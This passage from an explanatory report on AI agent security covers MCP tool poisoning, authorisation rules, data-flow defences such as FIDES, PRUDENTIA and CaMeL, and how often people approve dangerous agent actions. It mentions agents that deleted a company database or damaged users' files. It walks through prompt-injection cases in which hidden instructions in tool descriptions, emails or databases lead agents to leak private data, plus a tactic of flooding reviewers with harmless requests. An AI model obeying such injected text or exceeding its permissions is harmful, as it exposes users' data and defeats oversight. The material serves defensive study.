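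- choose maintained projects, audit their code and keep an inventory of servers
- group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle
- check every parameter, and treat every tool's output as untrusted
- run tools in sandboxes with the least access they need
- send outgoing traffic through a filter that allows only specified addresses
- sign messages and give them an expiry time
- log each call with its parameters and the identities involved
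- scan the company's network for unauthorised servers

Several of these defenses would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack. A signature proves that a description came from a particular server and wasn't altered in transit, but the attacker's server could have signed its own description. An outgoing filter would have blocked the weather server's leak but not the WhatsApp one, because the WhatsApp server had to be able to reach WhatsApp.

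Grouping tools by sensitivity is more useful here, because it would keep a fact-of-the-day tool away from private messages. The agency also advises caution about discovering tools at run time unless the application checks a server's origin or authorisation. This advice is sound but limited, because checking the origin at installation cannot detect a tool description that changes later.

### How the authorisation rules have changed

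MCP's authorisation rules mainly control who can get a token and where it works. AlgeriaTech dates their first major overhaul to March 2025, four months after the protocol's launch.

To deal with malicious servers that try to obtain tokens, the June 2025 version newly requires applications to state which server they want a token for, so that the login service can issue one that is valid only there (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A malicious server then can't use a token meant for itself to open the user's calendar on another server. Servers must also reject tokens that were not issued for them.

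In November 2025, the protocol added a way to request permissions in stages, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). A user can let an agent read files at first and wait until it tries to write before deciding whether to allow that.

The July 2026 version addresses a different theft, in which an attacker who runs one of the many login services an application may use can try to make the application send the attacker a login code that an honest service issued. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) now requires applications to check the issuer's name whenever the response includes one, and forbids them from reusing their credentials with another login service. The check gives no protection if the honest service leaves out its name, which the rules still allow.

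The new version also responds to some of the NSA's complaints. The agency objected that MCP servers could send requests to applications, reversing the usual direction. Under the release candidate, a server may do so only while handling a request from that application (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol also no longer has sessions, so there are no session identifiers to steal.

Servers that need to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now give the model an identifier to pass back. Each server has to check that the identifier belongs to the caller, or one user could open another's basket. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the new specification as moving critical security duties from the protocol to developers and operators.

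None of these rules would have stopped the three attacks above. In each, the trusted server used its own valid access, and the attacker never needed its token. Authorisation protects a token from theft, but it doesn't let a server check whether the model's request serves the user.

Large parts of the ecosystem also fall outside the rules. Authorisation is optional, and under Model Context Protocol's authorisation page, local servers should instead take credentials from the settings of the computer they run on. According to the project's own roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026), updated in November, existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. The project plans to finish a method that ties each token to its holder, so that a copied token is useless by itself. The next version is due on March 30, 2027.

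### The dispute over local servers

A local server is a program that the application starts on the user's computer by running a command from its settings. In April 2026, the company OX Security called this a design flaw in MCP. Anthropic replied that running the command requires the user's permission.

Running a local server requires starting a program, and people accept a similar risk whenever they install software. The disagreement is over how much weight to give a user's permission, and whether the protocol should do more to limit what the program can do once it starts.

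Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* mostly supports Anthropic's position. It states that stdio, which applications use to communicate with local servers, "itself is not inherently vulnerable". It requires applications that offer one-click installation to show the exact command in full, warn that it runs code on the user's computer and get explicit approval. It recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox.

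The same document describes an attack in which the user never sees an approval screen. Some applications use a background service to start local servers. An attacker who can run code inside the application's web page can steal the key to that service and use it to run any command.

Permission also gives less protection than it seems to, because the command often just names a package to download and run. Unless the command specifies an exact version, a user who approves it today also approves whatever the package's owner publishes next month, and the command will look the same. Anthropic's reply is reasonable for a developer who reads the code of one server before installing it, but weak for an office worker who installs ten, or for an application in which something other than the user can write the settings. In those cases, a mandatory sandbox would protect users better than another approval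 screen.

### What each control stops

The three attacks got in by different routes, so few controls would have stopped more than one of them.

| Control | WhatsApp: description changed after approval | Weather and bank: malicious from the start | GitHub: honest server, broad access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved registry | Only if somebody reviews later changes | Yes, if a reviewer reads the code | No |
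| Pinned and hashed descriptions | Yes | No | No |
| Renewed approval on change | Yes, if the reviewer rejects the change | No | No |
| Separate sessions by trust | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gateway with a list of allowed tools | No | Yes, if it blocks the tool that posts data | Only by blocking publication |
| Narrow authorisation | Only by removing the ability to send | Only by removing access to the balance | Yes |
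| Isolation of local servers | No | Yes, if the server can reach only its forecast provider | No |

An approved registry lists the servers that staff may install. The NSA recommends keeping one internally, partly because many popular servers are no longer maintained. A registry should identify each server by its exact address or package version, because names are not enough. MCP calls for unique tool names only within a single server, and two servers may share the same server name. The NSA warns that an attacker can exploit a name clash to run their tool in place of a legitimate one. The main gap in a registry is that reviewers approve servers one at a time, and GitHub's server would probably have passed.

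To pin a description, a company stores the description's hash when approving it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text does. If the application recomputes the hash each time it fetches the list, it can refuse any tool whose description has changed. This check would have caught the WhatsApp attack at the second launch. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* is a specification for software that checks MCP traffic. The software similarly compares each tool's parameters with a stored baseline and rates how serious a change is.

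The hash has to cover everything the server adds to the model's input before a call, including parameter descriptions, any general instructions from the server, and its prompt templates, where Croce and South put their malicious instructions. It can't cover tool results, because they are supposed to vary. A server whose description never changes can still start returning malicious text or pass the data it receives to someone else.

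When a hash no longer matches, somebody has to decide whether to accept the change, and most changes will be harmless. If a company has 40 approved servers and each revises a description once a quarter, it faces 160 decisions a year, or about three a week. A security team can read that many revisions with the old and new text side by side, but an employee who gets a pop-up in the middle of a task will probably click "allow". The company should therefore send these decisions to the person responsible for the server and keep the changed tool switched off until that person accepts the change.

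Separate sessions keep servers that the company doesn't fully trust away from servers that hold private data or can take important actions. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to label each tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action. An agent then avoids mixing the two colours. This would have stopped both malicious servers if somebody had labelled the fact tool red because of who wrote its description.

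Separating servers is not enough when one server contains both kinds of tool. GitHub's server does, and so does the WhatsApp server, which is why a single malicious message was enough in Invariant Labs' other experiment. The labels have to apply to individual tools. A session could then read chats through the WhatsApp server with the server's sending tool turned off.

MCP's labels are of limited help with this. A server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside systems, but no label shows whether the tool reads private data. Applications must treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol post acknowledges that risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. In March 2026 it listed five open proposals for new labels, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

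A gateway is a checkpoint between the application and its servers. The July version of the Model Context Protocol now requires each HTTP request to carry the tool's name in a header (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore allow or refuse the call without reading the message body, and servers reject requests whose header and body don't match. Microsoft's specification sensibly requires a gateway to refuse a call if any of its own checks fails to run.

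It is hard to tell from a tool's name what a call will do. In the WhatsApp attack the user wanted to send a message, so a gateway that checked only names would have let the call through. To stop it, the gateway would have had to read the body and notice that the number wasn't among the user's contacts. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on MCP security, notes that traditional firewalls cannot inspect the meaning of such messages. The NSA considers MCP-aware proxies immature and advises caution with them. Local servers don't use these headers, so their calls need a separate checkpoint inside the application.

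Narrow authorisation is the only control in the table that clearly stops the GitHub attack. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting with low-risk permissions such as reading and requesting others only when an operation needs them. Under the protocol's rules, however, if a server doesn't specify which permissions a task needs, the application requests every permission the server lists. When an application requests a new permission, it should also include those it requested before, so the token's permissions tend to grow over a long task. Companies should replace broad tokens with new, narrow ones when a task ends.

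Isolation limits the harm that a local server's own code can do. An isolated weather server that can contact only its forecast provider cannot send a bank balance anywhere else or read keys from the user's disk. Invariant Labs points out that isolation was irrelevant to its attack, because the model did the damage through a server that was working normally.

For an agent with private data, hashed tool descriptions and separate sessions are probably the best two defences to start with. Together they cover both attacks that used a malicious server, and neither depends on the model or the user recognising an attack. Non-malicious servers still need narrowly scoped tokens.

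### The case for discovery

Banning discovered tools would not necessarily make a company safer, because that depends on what employees would do instead. Employees who can't connect an approved server may paste an API key into a settings file or give the agent a command line. PocketOS lost its database through a token that its agent found in a file.

Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* describes an extension, now stable, that lets a company manage access to MCP servers centrally through its identity provider, the service that already handles employees' logins. Employees find their servers connected when they first log in, without authorising each one. An administrator should also be able to withdraw somebody's access in one place, instead of finding every copy of a key. But employees no longer decide about each server, and an administrator who grants access too broadly could connect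 everyone to a dangerous combination of servers on their first day.

Standard calls are also easier to log than the commands an agent writes on a command line. The July version standardizes the names of the labels that link related log entries. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, a company can use these labels to follow a call from the application through the server to any other system the server contacts. In the WhatsApp theft, an investigator could have used a log of the call parameters to find the attacker's number and every message sent to it, though the log would not have prevented the theft.

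The protocol also gives legitimate servers a better way to obtain consent. If a tool is about to delete three files, its server can reply with a question first. The application shows the question to the user and repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, wants to use this for database queries that would delete data. A raw request like the one PocketOS's agent sent gives the service no chance to ask. But as with Railway's `confirm: true` argument, the application has to put the question to a person, not the model.

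A server can also use discovery to limit which tools it describes to an agent, by returning only those the caller's permissions allow. An agent with read-only access then never receives a description of the deletion tool. The server should still check permissions on every call, in case the model generates the name of a tool it was not given.

A company can keep most of these benefits without letting tools change while an agent is running. It can run discovery in a test environment, review the resulting tools as a set, and store their hashes. The production system would then accept only that set until the next review. New features would arrive a week or two late, which most companies could tolerate for an agent that reads their private messages.

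## Data-flow rules and human approval: experiments on security and autonomy

Freezing an agent's tools limits which calls it can make, but the model still decides their order and the text in them. An agent with carefully reviewed tools can therefore still leak a private file. The Rule of Two prevents this by removing a whole capability, along with any work that needs it. Information-flow control lets the agent keep its tools and its loop, and blocks only calls that would send data to unauthorized recipients or let untrusted text trigger an action.

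If data-flow rules work, they limit the damage a compromised agent can do while letting it keep most of its autonomy. Experiments so far suggest that this is possible for many tasks, but much harder when the agent has to follow instructions in an untrusted document.

### Two labels and two rules

In the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, every piece of data carries two labels. The trust label records whether an attacker could have written the data, and the secrecy label lists who may read it. Basic taint tracking uses only the trust label.

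When a model combines several pieces of data, ordinary code computes the label of the result. If any piece is untrusted, the whole result is untrusted. The code also takes the intersection of the pieces' lists of permitted readers, so only people who may read every piece may read the result.

The code then checks each tool call against two rules before running it:

- **Trusted action:** the decision to make the call must rest only on trusted data.
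- **Permitted flow:** everyone who would receive the data must be allowed to read it.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply the first rule to calls that change something, such as a payment. A call that sends data out may satisfy either rule. If a call fails the check, the code blocks it or asks a person to approve it. The model plays no part in the check, so writing a more persuasive email does not help an attacker pass it.

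### An outside email, a private file and a message

Suppose Ana asks an agent to compare a supplier's quote with the company's budget and send the result to a colleague, Ben. The supplier, Sam, emailed the quote to Ana and Ben. Ana, Ben and Carla have permission to read the budget file.

| What the model has read | Trust | Who may read anything it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
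| Also Sam's email | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, Sam |
| Also the budget file | Untrusted | Ana, Ben |

The agent now tries to message Ben. The call fails the trusted-action rule because the context is untrusted, but the message goes through without anyone's approval because Ben is allowed to read both sources.

Suppose Sam's email contained a hidden instruction to reply with the full budget. Sam isn't allowed to read the budget, and the context is untrusted, so the call to send the reply fails both rules. The code blocks it even if the model treats the instruction as Ana's request. The code would also block a payment to Sam, because payments must pass the trusted-action rule.

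A message to Carla would fail too, even if it contained only figures from the budget, which she is allowed to read. The code can't detect which parts of the model's input were used in the message, so it treats all of them as used.

The order of the steps also matters. If Ana had asked the agent to send Sam the budget and the agent had not yet opened any email, the call would pass because only trusted data had influenced it. The rules treat this as Ana's deliberate decision to share a private file.

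### How FIDES keeps the planner's context trusted

In the example, the agent loses most of its freedom once it reads Sam's email. FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, delays this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work.

When the agent fetches the email, FIDES stores the body in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name, which the planner can pass to a tool. The planner can also use a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to find the price in the email and store it in another variable. The planner then sends the stored result to Ben. Sam's hidden instruction might make the quarantined model return a false price, but it can't add a recipient, because the planner never receives the instruction.

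Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the text before it can choose its next step. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information. A policy may allow a decision to depend on that little untrusted information. If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but its context is untrusted from then on.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Of the benchmark's injected attacks, 152 succeeded against a basic GPT-4o agent without rules. With the rules on, no attack that violated them succeeded against any agent tested.

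The same rules also blocked much legitimate work. The basic agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without them and 37.5% with them. On Slack tasks, its success rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. FIDES recovered part of the loss, completing 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks under the rules. Many of its remaining failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment, which is indistinguishable from an injection attack under the rules.

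### Counting approvals: FIDES and PRUDENTIA

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair. A protected agent gets no credit for a task if the rules block one call, while the unprotected agent may do anything. Real products rarely allow that and instead ask a person to approve consequential calls, so the researchers counted the approvals each kind of agent would need.

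They call this count the human-in-the-loop load. They count the calls in completed tasks that don't comply with the policy and so need human approval, total them for each run of the benchmark, and average the totals from five runs. The basic agent has no labels, so it needs approval for every consequential call.

The experiments had no human participants. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every request on the way to a successful result, and they measured the load on agents that were not under attack.

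They also built an agent, PRUDENTIA, on top of FIDES. FIDES enforces rules without showing them to its planning model, so the planner often breaks them needlessly. PRUDENTIA includes the rules in its tool descriptions and shows the planner whether its context is still trusted. Before opening a variable, the planner must give its reason for reading the text and list the tool calls it plans to make next.

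PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a document as trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a consequential call. An agent that reads the email directly needs ten approvals, whereas PRUDENTIA can ask the user once to endorse the email and then make all ten calls. If it only needs the text to answer a question, it can open the variable without asking. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent shortcut for secrecy, because whether somebody may share private data depends too much on the particular message.

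The AgentDojo results for two of the four models were as follows.

| Model | Agent | Tasks completed | Approval load | Completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Basic | 70.1% | 48.6 | 32.8% |
| o4-mini | Basic with data-flow rules | 70.1% | 34.6 | 42.5% |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 75.7% | 36.8 | 53.2% |
| o4-mini | PRUDENTIA | 73.2% | 19.2 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
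| GPT-5 | Basic with data-flow rules | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

The load counts approvals across the whole benchmark. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed about 71 of the 97 tasks and needed 19.2 approvals, or one for every 3.7 completed tasks. FIDES needed one for every two completed tasks. FIDES completed slightly more tasks, but the gap of 2.5 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation across PRUDENTIA's runs (5.2 points).

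With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every 11 completed tasks. It completed 72.7% of tasks with no approvals (last column), while the basic agent completed 72.3% with a person approving every consequential call. On this benchmark, an agent working alone within fixed data-flow rules could finish about as many tasks as a closely supervised one.

PRUDENTIA's advantage depends on the model. With o3-mini, the load was 16.4 for PRUDENTIA and 18.8 for FIDES. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed about three times as many approvals as FIDES (23.8 against 7.8), although it also completed more tasks. All four models are old; the newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Newer models would probably plan around the rules at least as well, but the paper has no results for them.

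The load also understates how many approval requests a user would see, because it leaves out failed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues observed that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting calls that broke the policy. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA failed about 26 tasks, and a real user would have received a series of pointless requests during many of them.

PRUDENTIA costs more to run than the basic agent with rules, because its instructions are long and it takes extra planning steps. With GPT-4o, its average task cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents, depending on the type of account, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent. The researchers had not tried to reduce PRUDENTIA's cost.

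PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses a browser to comment on or upvote a post on copies of GitLab and Reddit. Injected text diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no human approvals in these tests. But these tasks are unusually easy to protect, since an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

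### CaMeL: writing the plan first

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, goes further than FIDES by fixing the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Willison (April 2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as a rare advance.

A privileged model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program for the whole task. For Ana's request, the program might look like this:

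```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Sam")
price = quarantined_model("Find the quoted price", email)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_message(to="Ben", text=compare(price, budget))
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks the policy and can block the call or prompt the user. Programs in Code Mode give similar protection until the model reads a result and writes another program. CaMeL's privileged model never reads the results, so the protection lasts for the whole task.

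CaMeL's weakness is that its planner must anticipate what the program will need to do. If Sam writes that the price is in an attachment, an ordinary agent would open it, but the program in the example has no step for doing so. The planner would have had to write a branch for that case in advance.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured this cost on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinating agent delegated work to four specialists. Task completion fell from 87.5% to 82.1% with GPT-5.5 and from 88.4% to 67.0% with Claude Fable 5. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model, it fell from 64.3% to 20.5%. The average drop across five models was 21.6 percentage points. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. In some, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the coordinator's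 program continued without detecting the substitution.

An outside test on AgentDojo showed a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, which may have lowered its score.

Planning ahead is even harder for longer tasks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a desktop computer averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

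CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent reads a database of job applicants, a second sends messages and a third coordinates them. All three used CaMeL. The first agent and the coordinator handled an attacker's instruction in the database as data. The coordinator then pasted a summary containing the instruction into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent wrote the instruction into its plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

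The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark can no longer measure how much the strongest models gain from CaMeL.

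### Merging the policies of every tool in a session

FIDES and CaMeL check calls as they happen. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft, proposes a check that starts earlier, when an agent requests a set of tools. Each tool carries a policy that states how sensitive its data is, whether that data may leave the organisation, which parts of the network the tool may run in and how long a session may last. The system merges the policies of the requested tools and keeps the strictest value of each setting.

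For example, if one tool forbids sending data outside, the whole session does too. If one tool allows 48-hour sessions and another allows four-hour sessions, the session is limited to four hours. The system keeps only the network zones that every tool permits. Suppose one tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. The system rejects this set because no zone is common to all three tools. Checking the tools in pairs would miss the problem, since any two of them share a zone.

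Adding a tool can therefore only tighten the merged policy. The system also raises the session's sensitivity whenever the agent opens a more sensitive file, and never lowers it. If the agent then tries to send data outside in violation of the policy, the system ends the session.

The researchers tested the merging by listing combinations from a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The default mode rejects any set whose tools have different sensitivity levels. It blocked 95 of the 120 possible pairs of policies (79.2%) and 535 of the 560 triples (95.5%). A looser mode, which allows mixed levels as long as sensitive data can't reach an outbound tool, blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples.

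These percentages depend on how the researchers labelled the catalogue, and they count combinations rather than useful tasks. In the default mode, a coding agent couldn't read a file and update its to-do list in the same session, because the catalogue rates the file reader "confidential" and the to-do tool only "internal". In both modes, the email tool's policy is incompatible with every other policy in the catalogue.

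The researchers illustrated the part that works while an agent runs with three scenarios, but did not measure how many tasks a live agent could complete under the merged policies. The design is a reasonable way to reject plainly bad combinations, but how much work it would prevent is unknown. A company could reduce that loss by splitting a job into several sessions, if somebody controls what passes between them.

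### How often people approve the wrong thing

When a data-flow rule blocks a useful call, the usual solution is to ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues assume that this person stops every call that comes from an attack, but published figures suggest that people stop fewer than half.

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

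These testers were working on somebody else's code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. But its usage data for Claude Code supports the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

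Other studies found higher rates of refusal but still many mistakes. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, which briefly describes the next action, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. They were probably more alert than usual, since real users don't face an attack in half of the requests they review.

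In one of the study's scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. An injected note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks the user for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the approval prompt leaves out where the file's contents came from, which the user needs to know.

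People approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave them more information. They approved 32.5% when it included the exact arguments, the original instruction and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% when it also stated the combined consequence in one sentence, although the study was too small to establish that this last change made a difference. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt, twice as long as with the conventional one. People also refused a few more legitimate requests.

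Letting people set rules in advance may not help either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background who supervised an agent through a simulated day. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent later attempted seven actions per person that went beyond its task. In this group, 148 of those actions (about 60%) went through, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. People who judged every action separately blocked more.

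*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from ordinary use in which agents damaged users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make the action's effect clear, as when a user approves `python3 setup.py` without seeing what the script will do.

### What this means for approving every call

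Human approval is least effective when a team requires it for every call. If the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment applied, reducing a session from 60 approval requests to ten would raise a reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous one from about 5% to 17%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues that requesting approval more often can make a system less safe, because the reviewer stops reading the requests. An attacker could exploit this by triggering dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one.

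Data-flow rules therefore improve security partly by making approval rare. PRUDENTIA makes only 7.3 approval requests in a whole benchmark, so a person would have time to read each one. But even a fresh reviewer in Anthropic's experiment missed five out of six dangerous commands, so a call that could cause irreversible harm should be blocked rather than referred to the user. With GPT-5, blocking every call that PRUDENTIA would otherwise ask about lowers its completion rate from 80.0% to 72.7%, a drop that many companies could accept for payments or deletions.

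Endorsement needs particular care because a user who wrongly vouches for an email lets its hidden instructions steer every later call, with no further requests for approval. Wrongly approving a single call allows only one harmful action.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about style or scope, not danger. Still, users can judge a request better when it shows the whole job. CaMeL's programs would suit this kind of approval well because the agent can't depart from them afterwards.

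Another option is to replace the person with a classifier. In the same experiment, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%. The classifier is clearly better than a tired user, but it remains a probabilistic defence, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

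### Where data-flow rules fall short

The guarantees depend on somebody assigning the correct labels. AgentDojo came without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't label fields this way because it has no list of future attacks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives the example of a calendar event's description, which is trustworthy if the user wrote it and untrustworthy if somebody else did, so the same field can need different labels for different events.

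Automatic labelling makes mistakes too. Yan had a model classify 100 unfamiliar MCP tools by what they can do, such as sending, deleting or spending. The model's labels exactly matched those of human reviewers for 69% of the tools, though the sample deliberately included difficult ones. If a tool can delete data but lacks the label for it, no rule about deletion would apply to that tool.

FIDES, PRUDENTIA and CaMeL also treat tool descriptions as trusted. The instructions behind the WhatsApp theft would have reached the planning model as trusted text, so companies still need to pin descriptions.

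A permitted flow can also do harm. In Ana's example, a manipulated quarantined model could tell Ben that a ruinously high quote fits the budget, and the message would break no rule. Costa and colleagues found several such cases in their tests. AgentDojo counted them as successful attacks, for instance when the agent posted an attacker's harmless-looking text on Slack, but the researchers did not, because the policy allowed the action. Their result of zero successful attacks therefore means that no attack broke the rules they had written.

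Data can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose an agent books a meeting room in a shared calendar only if a confidential file says that a merger is going ahead. The booking contains nothing secret, but anyone who knows about the instruction can infer whether the merger is going ahead. FIDES doesn't prevent these leaks. Costa and colleagues considered preventing them too restrictive, because the agent could take almost no visible action after reading a secret.

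Finally, the rules do little to prevent a model's own mistakes. As far as anyone knows, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working from its owner's instructions and files. If those had been labelled as trusted, the trusted-action rule would have allowed the deletion. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their system can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, not as a check on hallucinations or misunderstood tasks.
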